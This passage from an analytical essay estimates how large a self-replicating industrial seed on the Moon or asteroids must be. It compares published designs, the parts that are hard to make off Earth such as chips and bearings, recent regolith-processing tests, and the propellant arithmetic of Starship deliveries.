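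This test shows only that the elements are there. A factory could have every element it needs and still lack a machine that makes ball bearings. Recovering 93 percent of the copper from soil that contains so little also looks very optimistic, given how much energy it takes to extract copper from ordinary silicate rock.

### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

The 12-tonne figure comes from *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, published in the *Journal of Aerospace Engineering* in January 2013. Metzger and colleagues drop the requirement that the first shipment reproduce itself. It only has to make a second set of machines, which may be worse than the first. They compare this set to the technology of the 1700s and expect the industry to advance from there to the 2000s within a few decades. Engineers already know how to make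 the technology of each stage, and Earth can send the difficult parts in the meantime.

The first set consists of the following equipment.

| Equipment | Number | Total mass (kg) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution and backup | 1 | 2,000 | – |
| Excavators | 5 | 445 | 1.5 |
| Chemical plants, for gases and for solids | 2 | 1,526 | 11.2 |
| Metals refinery | 1 | 1,038 | 10.0 |
| Solar cell manufacturer | 1 | 188 | 0.5 |
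| 3D printers for small parts | 4 | 752 | 20.0 |
| 3D printers for large parts | 4 | 1,276 | 20.0 |
| Robot assemblers | 3 | 450 | 1.2 |
| Total | 21 | 7,675 | 64.4 |

This set processes 20 kilograms of soil an hour and produces 4 kilograms of parts. If it has power 70 percent of the time, it makes about 25 tonnes of parts a year, more than three times its own mass.

The next generation is much heavier, though. Early lunar refineries would produce what Metzger and colleagues call "mongrel alloys", mixtures of whatever metals come out of the soil. These alloys are weak, so parts made from them have to be thicker. The model accounts for this with a crudeness factor, the mass of a machine divided by the mass of its first-generation equivalent. The factor is 2.5 for the second generation, so a replacement set weighs about 19 tonnes, and the original printers take about nine months to produce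 it.

The model is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time through six generations, with an extra half-step after the second.

| Generation | Who controls it | What it adds | Electronics from Earth | Crudeness factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Operators on Earth or at a lunar outpost | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | All, inside finished machines | 1.0 |
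| 2.0 | Operators on Earth | More output of the same materials | Complete electronics boxes | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | Operators on Earth | Plastics, rubber, crude electronic components | Complete electronics boxes | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | Operators, with trials of autonomy | Larger plants, circuit boards | 10%, including the chips | 1.5 |
| 4.0 | Robots under close supervision | Advanced materials, lithography machines | 5% | 1.0 |
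| 5.0 | Robots under loose supervision | Computer chips, complete robots | 1% | 1.0 |
| 6.0 | Robots, almost alone | Everything else | None | 1.0 |

Each generation normally replaces the one before it, except for the solar cells and robots, which stay in use. Metzger and colleagues consider this overly conservative, but it leaves some room for breakdowns. Generation 2.5 instead works alongside 2.0, because the industry urgently needs a wider range of materials.

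The move to autonomy does not require very intelligent robots. The paper uses a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec, on which a "lizard" identifies objects by their function and a "mouse" learns from success and failure. Moravec expected robots to reach the lizard level by 2020 and the mouse level by 2030, and the lunar industry needs robots only at the mouse level by the end of the build-up. The plan requires much less than AGI, although faster robots would reduce the mass it has to land.

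Chip-making needs dust-free buildings, so the third generation also makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the seed. The fourth generation sets aside 10 tonnes of metal to reinforce the buildings.

### Twelve tonnes or forty-one

At full speed, with a new generation every two years, the industry needs 41 tonnes landed from Earth and grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 humanoid robots. At half speed it needs only 12 tonnes, spread over about 20 years, but ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Each landed tonne yields 13 tonnes of industry in the slow case and almost 1,000 in the fast one.

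The slow case needs less from Earth because it builds little while it depends on imports. Its mass stays near 100 tonnes until it can make everything itself, then grows exponentially. Half speed is about the slowest pace that meets Metzger and colleagues' goals for survival and growth.

They point out that NASA's 1980 factory also weighed 100 tonnes, and take this agreement as evidence that the order of magnitude is right. I think it is weak evidence.

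The 1980 team chose a 100-tonne seed partly to suit the rockets of that time. The later plateau depends on how much the model slows production.

### Printers, sunlight and robots

Printing speed has the largest effect on how long each generation takes. Commercial printers of the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, while the main results are based on 0.5. At the commercial speed, a generation could take 10 years to produce the next, while machines failed and operators' wages added up.

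Sending more printers helps only up to a point, because the industry has to reproduce those too. Even with an unlimited number, it cannot copy itself faster than a printer can print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues put this limit at about 3 months for a 300-kilogram printer that prints 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 percent of the time, or 7.5 months with crude materials. Those inputs give nearly 6 months, or 15 with crude materials, so slow printers are a worse problem than the paper suggests.

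To solve this, they propose printing moulds and casting most parts in iron or aluminium, which they expect to reach 1 kilogram an hour. A 2004 lunar factory design by Gregory Chirikjian, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes, also relies on casting, but for closure: castings can be used to make new moulds, whereas a factory that sinters parts with a laser must also make lasers.

Growth depends heavily on sunlight. The 70 percent figure requires a site on one of the almost permanently lit peaks near the poles, with solar cells that follow the Sun. Nearer the equator, the industry would have power about 40 percent of the time, and its net growth would fall by more than a factor of ten. The loss compounds because each generation would make only 57 percent as much as it otherwise would, so after five generations the output would be about 6 percent as large.

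The landed mass depends on how fast the robots work. If they take three times as long to assemble each machine, the total rises from 41 tonnes to about 83, because the early generations need more robots and those come from Earth. If better software makes them three times as fast, the total falls to about 12 tonnes. Even with the slow robots, extending the build-up by six to eight years keeps the landed mass at or below 41 tonnes.

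Imports grow exponentially if lunar industry never makes its own chips, and Metzger and colleagues found the same when it makes no electronics at all. Each robot contains 15 kilograms of electronics, so 100,000 robots alone would need 1,500 tonnes, about 37 times everything landed in the full-speed case. Importing only the chips would delay the problem without solving it. If chips made up a hundredth of the electronics' mass, imports would total 15 tonnes at the same stage, but would reach 1,500 tonnes before the number of robots had doubled seven more times.

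The authors acknowledge that the model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the machines from Earth. It does not explicitly account for building storage tanks or for radiation and micrometeoroid damage to solar cells. It also ignores economies of scale, which would help.

A more serious weakness is that the model takes closure as an input. The shares of electronics made on the Moon, which rise from 90 percent in the third generation to 100 percent in the sixth, are targets, and the spreadsheet doesn't check whether third-generation machines could make fourth-generation ones. The return of the crudeness factor to 1.0 is also assumed. The model therefore shows how little Earth would have to send if lunar industry improved on this schedule, but it provides much less evidence that the schedule is achievable.

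### Estimates since 2013

Most later designs also start with a small seed. Justin Lewis-Weber's 2016 concept, summarised in *Design Limits on Large Space Stations*, sends one lightweight factory to the Moon, where it copies itself, makes parts for solar power satellites and builds an electromagnetic track, called a mass driver, to launch them. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, Ellery (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it starts making copies. This combines the two older ideas, with a shipment close in mass to that of Metzger and colleagues and a full-grown factory the size of NASA's. The tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, and the factory would probably depend most on Earth during this period because it would not yet have its full set of abilities.

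*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* sets a goal of eight tons for a probe that needs neither resupply nor direction from Earth. The paper compares the probe with the equipment list of Metzger and colleagues, but the probe only has to turn one asteroid into the framework of one station, not start an economy. It does this using tools more primitive than those it brought, and it carries items it cannot make, such as Fresnel lenses.

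Work on the hardware has made real progress but is still at an early stage, a long way from a plant that runs unattended for years. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports laboratory work that went all the way from imitation lunar highland soil to aluminium wire for 3D printing. Ellery's group has also 3D-printed electric motors.

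The most sceptical recent treatment is Mikhail Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*. Shubov thinks a fully autonomous self-replicating factory may be possible only after people have colonised the solar system. The guided factory he proposes instead would still get its most complicated machinery from Earth, and would need thousands of astronauts if built anywhere other than the Moon. Total shipments from Earth may rise once exponential growth begins.

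Shubov defines seed mass as the minimum mass of a factory that can produce everything needed for growth, but calls finding it a complicated engineering task and does not propose a figure. The paper's growth forecast implies one, because the colony reaches several million tons after 10 to 12 doublings. If "several" means four, the colony must weigh between about 1,000 and 4,000 tons when exponential growth begins, which is within O'Neill's range. This inference is rough because the paper's doubling counts are inconsistent. The abstract gives about 50 doublings to reach a civilisation that surrounds the Sun with habitats, while the individual stages add up to between 55 and 63.

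The choice of machines helps to explain the larger scale. Shubov measures industrial equipment by the time it takes to produce its own mass. A 25-ton machine for making thin steel pipe takes two days, while one of Metzger and colleagues' large printers, at 0.5 kilograms an hour, takes almost four weeks. The pipe machine produces far more for its weight, but it makes only pipe and weighs more than three times as much as Metzger and colleagues' entire seed. Specialised machines therefore suit an industry of thousands of tonnes, while a small seed has to use slow machines that can make many things.

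### Why the figures differ by a factor of hundreds

The 1970s figure of 3,000 tons is almost 400 times the 2013 figure of 7.7 tonnes, but the two measure different things.

| Design | Mass | What the mass covers | What Earth sends afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill-era build-up studies | 3,000 tons | Equipment for a crewed industry | Parts the industry cannot make |
| Space Studies Institute workshops | 15–107 tons | A partially self-replicating factory | Parts the factory cannot make |
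| *Space Solar Power Review* | 58 tonnes | One copy of a facility, without its habitat | 10% of every copy |
| NASA | 100 tonnes | A factory meant to copy itself | Nothing, or 5–10% if that is cheaper |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes | Tools that cannot copy themselves | 4.3 to 33.3 tonnes |
| *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids* | 8 tons | A goal for a probe that builds one station | Nothing |
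| Ellery | 10 tonnes | A seed that must grow tenfold before copying itself | Nothing, if it achieves closure |

The seed shrank from 3,000 tons to about 100 partly because the later designs used more automation and partly because their purpose had changed. The early studies estimated what it would take to build up a useful industry with people on site, whereas the workshops looked for the smallest plant that could begin to grow.

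The seed's mass falls by a factor of 13, from 100 tonnes in NASA's design to 7.7 in the newer one. Lower output explains a factor of two, since NASA's factory makes 100 tonnes of machinery in a working year, or about 50 in a calendar year, while the newer seed makes 25 tonnes of parts. Most of the remaining factor of six or so seems to come from giving the newer seed easier work.

The newer seed's excavators are lighter than NASA's mining robots, but not relative to the soil they have to move. Metzger and colleagues list 0.35 tonnes of excavators, without their electronics, compared with NASA's 4.4 tonnes of robots, and credit later trade studies and field tests for the reduction. However, NASA's factory would have to process about 2,250 tonnes of soil per calendar year for full closure, while the newer seed takes in only about 120. The seed uses 5 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of parts,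 in the range where Freitas and Zachary found that a factory could get most of its elements but not all of them.

A seed of about 10 tonnes is therefore plausible as a first set of tools, provided that Earth keeps sending parts and the industry eventually learns to make them. The best-documented figure for a factory that can reproduce itself completely from the day it lands is 100 tonnes. That figure could easily be several times too low, because nobody has listed every machine such a factory needs.

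Little work went into these numbers. NASA's design came from a ten-week summer study, and the 12- and 41-tonne figures came from a spreadsheet. Shubov estimates that designing the system that shapes and assembles parts could alone take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theoretical and experimental work. A million AI engineers working at human speed could put in 200,000 expert-years in about ten weeks, but the experiments would still take as long as the furnaces and test chambers take to run.

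## The parts that are hardest to make off Earth

An industry with high closure still imports a few percent of its equipment, mostly light parts that are hard to make. In the seed from Metzger and colleagues, electronics make up about 390 of the 7,675 kilograms. A lunar industry with the same mix of machines could reach about 95 percent closure by making everything except the electronics.

To see how much each class of part matters, suppose an industry adds 1,000 tonnes of equipment a year.

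| Class of part | Share of new equipment | Yearly import (tonnes) | What local production needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, as complete boxes | 5% | 50 | Circuit boards, simple components, chips |
| Chips alone (included above) | 0.05% | 0.5 | Very pure silicon and chemicals, lithography |
| Motors and gears | 2% | 20 | Iron cores, insulated wire, accurate shafts |
| Plastics and seals | 1% | 10 | Carbon, hydrogen and a chemical plant |
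| Bearings | 0.5% | 5 | Hard steel and very fine grinding |
| Copper | 0.1% | 1 | Huge amounts of soil, or a substitute |
| Lubricants | 0.01% | 0.1 | Rare elements or complex chemistry |

The electronics share comes from the 2013 seed, and the chip share is again based on the assumption that chips make up a hundredth of the electronics' mass. The other shares are guesses, useful only for showing the scale. Importing everything in the table would take about 86 tonnes a year and give a closure of 91 percent. Importing only the chips would take half a tonne a year and give a closure of 99.95 percent.

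### Motors, bearings and seals

Metzger and colleagues expect lunar industry to make the structural parts of its robots from the third generation on, while Earth still supplies the cameras, computers, motors and sensors. Motors look like the easiest of these to make locally. A basic motor needs an iron core, insulated wire and a shaft that spins without wobbling, and Ellery's group has already 3D-printed some. For the same resistance, aluminium wire needs a cross-section about 60 percent larger than copper wire, but it weighs half as much. Strong permanent magnets usually contain neodymium, which is present at 38 parts per million in the soil of the lunar maria, according to NASA's 1980 study. Electromagnets don't need neodymium, but they make the motor heavier.

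Sensors range from a switch, which is little more than two contacts and a spring, to a camera, whose image sensor is itself a chip. The 50 tonnes of electronics includes most of their mass.

Making bearings accurately enough is harder than making the steel for them. Ordinary bearing steel contains about 1 percent carbon. At the 93 percent recovery NASA's team assumed, a tonne of that steel needs the carbon from about 100 tonnes of maria soil, which is manageable. But the balls in a good bearing are round to within a fraction of a micrometre, and the machine that grinds them needs good bearings too. Launching only five tonnes of bearings a year from Earth would postpone the problem.

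Most ordinary oils evaporate in a vacuum, so spacecraft often use a dry film of molybdenum disulphide as a lubricant. Getting enough molybdenum for one kilogram of it would mean processing about 1,200 tonnes of soil from the lunar maria. But a film one micrometre thick weighs only 5 grams per square metre, so 100 kilograms would cover 20,000 square metres. There is no reason to make it on the Moon until the industry is enormous.

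How hard plastics are to make depends on where the factory is. Polyethylene is 86 percent carbon, so a tonne of it would use up the carbon in almost 9,000 tonnes of maria soil. A tonne of silicone rubber, which is largely silicon and oxygen, would use up the carbon in about 3,400 tonnes. Plastics are much easier to make where there is polar ice. Metzger and colleagues' plant for solids weighs 763 kilograms and produces a kilogram an hour, or about 6 tonnes a year if it has power 70 percent of the time. Two such plants could supply the 10 tonnes in the table if they work as well on plastics as they do in the model.

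### Scarce elements and the supplies that factories use up

Away from the Moon's ice deposits, extracting a tonne of carbon takes about 10,300 tonnes of maria soil, a tonne of nitrogen about 11,300 and a tonne of copper about 75,000. NASA's 18-element recipe needs only 45,000 tonnes of soil for 1,000 tonnes of machinery. Using aluminium wiring and importing a tonne of copper a year is clearly better than digging for copper.

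Nitrogen serves mainly as a process gas and, in ammonia, as a coolant. Factories can reuse it, so yearly imports only need to replace what leaks. A plant that holds 10 tonnes and loses a tenth each year must import one tonne a year. The steel itself also contains little carbon, about 1.5 tonnes in a yearly output of 300 tonnes at half a percent carbon.

Process supplies can weigh much more. Aluminium smelters on Earth burn roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon electrodes per tonne of metal. If the 1,000 tonnes of new equipment contained 200 tonnes of aluminium, smelting it would consume about 80 tonnes of carbon a year, nearly the mass of all the imported parts. A lunar smelter would have to recover the carbon from its exhaust gas or use electrodes that do not burn.

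*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns against leaving such things out as closure rises. Its list includes high-purity reagents, process atmospheres, electrodes and analytical standards, the samples of known composition that laboratories use to calibrate instruments. It also gives a way to test whether local production saves mass. Suppose a plant makes Q tonnes a year, each tonne replaces μ tonnes of imports, and each uses ι tonnes of imported feed and consumables. Leaving out power and maintenance, a plant of mass M₀ saves its own mass after

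t = M₀ / ((μ − ι) × Q)

years. If ι is as large as μ, it never does, however much it produces.

The paper's full model includes the power supply. In its example, a plant with an output of 100 tonnes a year recovers its imported mass within ten years even if it runs only 2.3 percent of the time. It must run 6.8 percent of the time if each tonne it makes replaces only half a tonne of imports. The mass of the power plant is therefore unlikely to rule out local production of bulk goods. Poor ore or machines that nobody can restart would be more serious problems.

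### Chips: a huge factory for a tiny product

The same test gives a very different result for chipmaking. According to Intel (2024), the most advanced lithography machine weighs more than 150 tonnes and arrived in Oregon in more than 250 crates. It weighs about 20 times as much as Metzger and colleagues' whole seed, and it only projects the pattern onto the silicon. Other machines deposit, etch, clean and test every layer.

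A typical Intel chip factory holds 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Building it takes 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, 75,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 35,000 tons of structural steel. At 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, the concrete weighs 1.44 million tonnes, and the concrete and steel together weigh about 1.55 million tonnes. Windows Central's *Inside Intel's Fab 52* gives matching figures for the concrete and reinforcing steel in a new factory in Arizona.

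TrendForce puts that factory's capacity at around 10,000 wafers a week at full production. Wafers are thin discs of silicon that are cut into chips, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams. A year's output is therefore about 66 tonnes, before subtracting rejects and the silicon lost in thinning and cutting. At that rate, the factory would need more than 23,000 years to produce its own mass in wafers.

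Most of a chip factory's mass is concrete and steel, which a lunar industry could replace with local material. The tools are harder to replace. If they average 10 tonnes each, which is a guess, the factory's 1,200 tools weigh 12,000 tonnes, about as much as 180 years' worth of its wafers. At half a kilogram of chips per tonne of equipment, the same mass of imported chips would supply 24 million tonnes of lunar industry. Below that size, sending chips takes less launch mass than sending the tools to make them.

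A lunar chip factory could be simpler than Intel's. Metzger and colleagues propose basic lithography machines that make chips with fewer transistors, which would be adequate for simple equipment. If a complete set of these tools weighed 100 tonnes, it would start to reduce the mass launched from Earth once the industry passed about 200,000 tonnes. The right time to start making chips depends mostly on how light a working chip plant can be, and nobody has designed one around lunar supplies in enough detail to settle this.

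Water is one of those supplies. MKS's *Ultrapure Water for Semiconductor Manufacturing* cites a 2011 industry figure of 7 litres per square centimetre of wafer. For a 300-millimetre wafer, that is about 5 tonnes of water for 128 grams of silicon. Even if the factory recycled 99 percent of the water, it would lose 50 kilograms per wafer, almost 400 times the wafer's mass. If the replacement water came from Earth, ι would far exceed μ, and making chips on the Moon would increase imports. Polar ice can supply the replacement water instead, as long as the factory can purify it.

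Many other chipmaking inputs must also be very pure. Chipmaking uses more than 100 types of chemicals and materials, some with impurities measured in parts per trillion, according to McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America*. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Race to Parts Per Quadrillion*, a manager at the materials company Brewer Science says parts per trillion is the current standard and parts per quadrillion is the next goal. A lunar plant could use older processes with looser limits, but it would still need instruments sensitive enough to check whether a batch meets them.

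### What laboratories have made from imitation lunar soil

Work on the heavy materials is much further along. In late 2024, NASA and the company Lunar Resources tested molten regolith electrolysis, which melts soil and passes a current through it to separate oxygen from metal. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reactor processed 25 kilograms of imitation soil in a vacuum and produced an average of 0.07 kilograms of oxygen an hour for nine hours. NASA says the test also made metals, and that the agency had never before produced molecular oxygen this way.

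The total is about 0.63 kilograms of oxygen, or about 6 percent of the oxygen in 25 kilograms of soil. The hourly rate is about a twenty-fifth of the rate Metzger and colleagues assume for their gas plant. The test is good evidence that the process works in a vacuum, but weak evidence of how long a reactor full of corrosive melt would last.

Another method uses carbon to pull oxygen out of hot soil. Sierra Space tested an automated reactor of this kind in a thermal vacuum chamber in summer 2024, according to *Environmental Testing of a Fully Automated Carbothermal Reactor for Lunar Oxygen Production*. Concentrated sunlight heats the reactor, as it does the NASA prototype in *Prototype Demonstration of an Integrated Solar Concentrator System and Carbothermal Reactor*. Solar heating saves electricity, but a lunar plant would have to recycle nearly all of the carbon.

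Blue Origin has gone furthest towards finished products. *Blue Alchemist Technology Powers Our Lunar Future* (2023) reports that the company has made solar cells, cover glass and aluminium wire from imitation soil. Its electrolysis reactor extracts iron, then silicon, then aluminium, and a further step purifies the silicon to more than 99.999 percent. The company says it made the cells using only products from the reactor, without water or toxic chemicals. If this works in production, it would remove the need for many imports from Earth. The announcement gives no figures for the cells' efficiency or the plant's output.

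Silicon that is 99.999 percent pure can contain up to 10 parts per million of impurities. Chipmakers usually want no more than about one part per billion, so Blue Origin's silicon might need to be 10,000 times purer to make ordinary chips.

The system passed its critical design review in September 2025, according to Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* (2025), and the company planned an autonomous demonstration for 2026. In an interview with Marks (2026), its lead technologist, Vlada Stamenkovic, described a test in vacuum chambers in which soil goes in at one end and a solar cell comes out at the other, without anyone touching it. The oxygen has to bubble out of the melt, a process that depends on gravity. Blue Origin cannot reproduce lunar gravity for the test, so it relies on computer simulations of the melt at one-sixth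 of Earth's gravity.

Stamenkovic also told Marks that chemical processing on the Moon needs about a megawatt of power to have an effect. Blue Origin's newer oxygen system, Air Pioneer, needs about that much, according to heise online's *Blue Origin extracts oxygen from regolith*. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* assumes 2 megawatts for a fully grown 20-tonne factory module. The equipment in Metzger and colleagues' seed uses only 64 kilowatts, although solar heat supplies some of the energy it needs. A small seed could still run small chemical reactors, but these newer figures suggest it would have little power to spare.

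Moon Monday's *Blue origin to hunt for a lunar oasis* calls the project intriguing but says NASA plans to keep bringing lunar power equipment from Earth for at least a decade. These reactor tests were all done on Earth with imitation soil, and none made spare parts for the reactors.

### How far redesign could go

Advanced AI might close much of the remaining gap by designing equipment that doesn't need the parts that are hardest to make off Earth. NASA's 18-element recipe and the primitive local tools in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* are early examples. Engineers on Earth have had little reason to search for such designs, because they can order the better part. AI systems could search through far more combinations of materials and processes than NASA's summer team could.

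Redesigned parts can also be heavier on the Moon than in most spacecraft engineering, because extra mass from local soil uses no launch capacity. A part that needs no imports can be an improvement even if it is five times heavier than the original. However, heavier parts slow the factory's growth, since it has to make all the additional mass.

Sceptics can point out that chipmakers already spend enormous sums on improving their processes, yet those processes have become harder to supply. *Purer than pure* (2025) traces the industry's demand for silicon, aluminium, neon and gold, and finds that purity requirements leave it dependent on a small number of specialised factories. It predicts that smaller transistors will increase this dependence. The Moon has plenty of silicon and aluminium, but NASA lists gold at under 3 parts per billion in maria soil. According to McKinsey, a new Arizona factory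 run by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reached yields on a par with established plants, but building it did not by itself secure its supply of chemicals.

This is strong evidence about how today's best chips are made, but weaker evidence about what chipmaking physically requires. Chipmakers optimise for speed and cost, and a company that can buy pure neon has no reason to develop a process without it. Much worse chips would be good enough for many jobs in a lunar industry. A furnace controller needs very little computing, and if a robot is on the Moon, operators can run much of its software from Earth.

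AI cannot work out a simplified manufacturing process by design alone, because finding out which impurities ruin it takes test batches and the tools to make them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts that a machine civilisation would close its supply chains in stages, and would at first still depend on Earth for precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts. That seems more plausible than a sudden jump to full self-sufficiency.

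### A satellite with imported chips

A solar-powered computing satellite is a useful test because most of it is simple to make and a small part is extremely hard. A presentation by Blue Origin (2024) lists solar panels, wires and radiators among the things that could be made with materials from lunar soil. The masses below are rough estimates for a satellite with 100 kilowatts of processors.

| Part | Basis | Mass (kg) | Source |
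|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 490 m² at 15% efficiency, 3 kg/m² | 1,470 | Moon |
| Radiators | 83 m² at 57 °C, both sides radiating, 5 kg/m² | 415 | Moon |
| Frame and wiring | Assumed | 500 | Moon |
| Processor boards | 100 boards of 1 kW and 2 kg each | 200 | Earth |
| Radio, sensors and thrusters | Assumed | 100 | Earth |
| Total | | 2,685 | |

Earth supplies 300 kilograms, or 11 percent of the total. The bare processor and memory chips weigh only about 3 grams per board, or 0.3 kilograms for all 100 boards. The rest of each board is the circuit board itself, connectors, power components and metal for spreading heat. If all of that could be made on the Moon, along with the radio, sensors and thrusters, the imported share would fall to about a hundredth of a percent, plus a few grams for the other electronics.

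Redesign therefore looks very promising for almost everything except the chips. For example, solid aluminium fins could replace radiators that use ammonia, though this would make the satellite heavier. But if locally made chips used 100 times as much energy for the same computing, the satellite would need 100 times the panels and radiators, almost 190 tonnes of them, to avoid importing 300 grams of chips.

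For one satellite, or a thousand, importing the chips is clearly better. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a commercial roadmap to add about 1 terawatt of computing in space each year, and eventually 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year using lunar manufacturing. One terawatt would require ten million of these satellites. Their bare chips would weigh 3,000 tonnes, nearly as much as all the payload that rockets launched in 2025, and making them would take the full output of at least 45 factories like Intel's in Arizona. Complete boards and the other imported parts would bring the weight to 3 million tonnes.

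At 500 terawatts a year, even the bare chips would weigh 1.5 million tonnes. An industry building on this scale will eventually have to make advanced chips in space, but it could grow very large before then by making the boards there first.

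## Getting the seed to the Moon, an asteroid or Mercury

A seed in low Earth orbit still has to change its speed by 5 to 16 kilometres per second, depending on its destination. The Moon, Mercury and the asteroids have no air to brake against, so the spacecraft has to slow down with its engines and carry the propellant for braking through every earlier burn.

### From delta-v to tonnes

Engineers usually rate an engine by its specific impulse, the number of seconds for which a kilogram of propellant can produce a thrust equal to that kilogram's weight on Earth. Multiplying that by 9.81 gives the exhaust speed vₑ in metres per second. Metzger and colleagues assume a hydrogen engine with a specific impulse of 455 seconds, or an exhaust speed of 4.46 kilometres per second.

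The rocket equation can also be written as m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ). That would be the gear ratio of a ship whose tanks and engines weighed nothing. Metzger (2023), in *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant*, allows for their mass, which gives

G = 1 / [(1 + f) × e^(−Δv/vₑ) − f]

Here f is the mass of the tanks, engines and structure divided by the starting mass of cargo and propellant. If f is 0.05, the bracket falls to zero at 13.6 kilometres per second, so a single-stage hydrogen ship that needs more than this can't deliver any cargo, however large the ship is. Longer trips need several stages that drop their empty tanks, and the total gear ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. Landing on the Moon from low Earth orbit takes about 6 kilometres per second. Two stages that provide 3 kilometres per second each have a gear ratio of 2.06 per stage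 and 4.2 in total, close to the published figure of 4.

The table applies the formula to four destinations. The delta-v to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, is the one Metzger and colleagues use. The other three are rounded values for standard transfers.

| Destination | Chemical delta-v (km/s) | Chemical gear ratio | Electric delta-v (km/s) | Electric gear ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
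| Lunar surface | 6 | 4.2 | 8, plus 1.9 chemical to land | 2.2 |
| Easily reached near-Earth asteroid | 5 | 3.3 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Ceres | 9.5 | 10 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Mercury's surface | 16 | 47 | 29, plus 3.1 chemical to land | 8.5 |

An electric thruster uses electricity to expel charged gas at very high speed. The table uses an assumed specific impulse of 3,000 seconds, about 6.6 times that of the hydrogen engine, and an f of 0.2 to allow for large solar arrays. The thrust is tiny, so the ship spirals slowly away from Earth. It needs a higher delta-v than a chemical rocket, which can fire hard deep in Earth's gravity, where each burn adds the most energy. The gear ratio is still much lower, but landing on the Moon or Mercury requires a chemical engine because electric thrust is too weak to hold a ship up against their gravity.

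Electric propulsion saves propellant but takes more time and power. NASA's Dawn spacecraft used it to reach Ceres in 2015, seven and a half years after launch, including 14 months at another asteroid. Moving 100 tonnes of cargo to Ceres would use about 145 tonnes of propellant. Making the trip in three years at 60 percent efficiency would take an average of 1.1 megawatts, about ten times what the International Space Station uses. Dawn's propellant was xenon, but 145 tonnes is more than the world produces in a year, so a ship this size would probably use argon.

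Gravity assists also save propellant but lengthen the trip. A spacecraft that flies close to a planet can gain or lose speed relative to the Sun without burning propellant. NASA's MESSENGER took more than six and a half years to reach Mercury, with flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury, while a direct transfer takes about three and a half months. Such flybys could reduce the delta-v to Mercury's surface to about 10 kilometres per second and the gear ratio from 47 to about 11.

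For the same mass in low Earth orbit, the slow route delivers a seed about four times heavier than the fast route does, equivalent to 2.1 doublings, but takes about six years longer. If the seed can make everything it needs, the slow route therefore leads to more industry only if doubling takes more than about three years.

### Landing 100 tonnes with Starship

According to SpaceX's *The Moon*, a Starship that refills in orbit could deliver up to 100 tons to the lunar surface. One landing could therefore carry NASA's 1980 factory, or all the cargo that Metzger and colleagues' full-speed plan needs from Earth. SpaceX offers cargo flights from 2028 at the earliest, at $100 million a tonne, so 100 tonnes would cost $10 billion.

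Tanker Starships first fill a depot in low Earth orbit. The lander then launches with its cargo, docks with the depot, fills its tanks and leaves for the Moon. Suppose that the lander weighs 100 tonnes empty and that its methane engines have an exhaust speed of 3.63 kilometres per second, both of which are assumptions. It touches down weighing 200 tonnes, so it has to leave low Earth orbit weighing

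200 × e^(6 / 3.63) ≈ 1,040 tonnes

About 840 tonnes of that is propellant. Delivering it would take nine tanker flights at 100 tonnes each, or six at 150 tonnes. Neither figure allows for propellant that boils away in orbit.

Published counts vary much more than this. An older SpaceNews report gives "ten-ish" refuelling flights. isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development* gives "more than 10", with a launch every six days from Florida and Texas. Former NASA administrator Michael Griffin told Congress in 2025 that estimates ran from 10 to 20. Gizmodo's *NASA’s Moon Plan Depends on 15 Starship Launches* covers a June 2026 report by NASA's Inspector General that raises the minimum to 15. *NASA Safety Panel Says a Starship Moon Landing Needs 22 Launches* (Phelan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Charlie Precourt of NASA's safety panel gave the latest estimate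 as around 22, and Elon Musk replied that 6 to 8 was more likely.

The recent counts are for landing astronauts, in a ship that has to take off again. On the same assumptions, a crewed lander with 10 tonnes of payload needs about 9.15 kilometres per second in total and 1,260 tonnes of propellant, one and a half times as much propellant as the one-way cargo ship. By Musk's count, each tanker would then have to deliver about 160 to 210 tonnes. Precourt's count would require only 57 tonnes of useful propellant per flight, which leaves a lot of room for boil-off and for tankers that carry less than planned. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the lander would refuel in two separate orbits, and a tanker going to the higher one has to burn some of its own load to get there.

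A cargo ship needs about two-thirds as much propellant as a crewed one, so counts of 15 and 22 refuelling flights for astronauts become 10 and 15 for cargo. At 100 tonnes a flight, the cargo and its propellant total 1,100 to 1,600 tonnes in low Earth orbit, or 11 to 16 tonnes for each tonne of cargo landed. This gear ratio is far above the usual 4 because methane gives a lower exhaust speed than hydrogen and the ship also lands its own 100 tonnes of tanks and engines. If the factory could cut up the lander and use the steel, it would get another large load of refined metal. For a seed of 10 tonnes, a smaller hydrogen lander might do much better.

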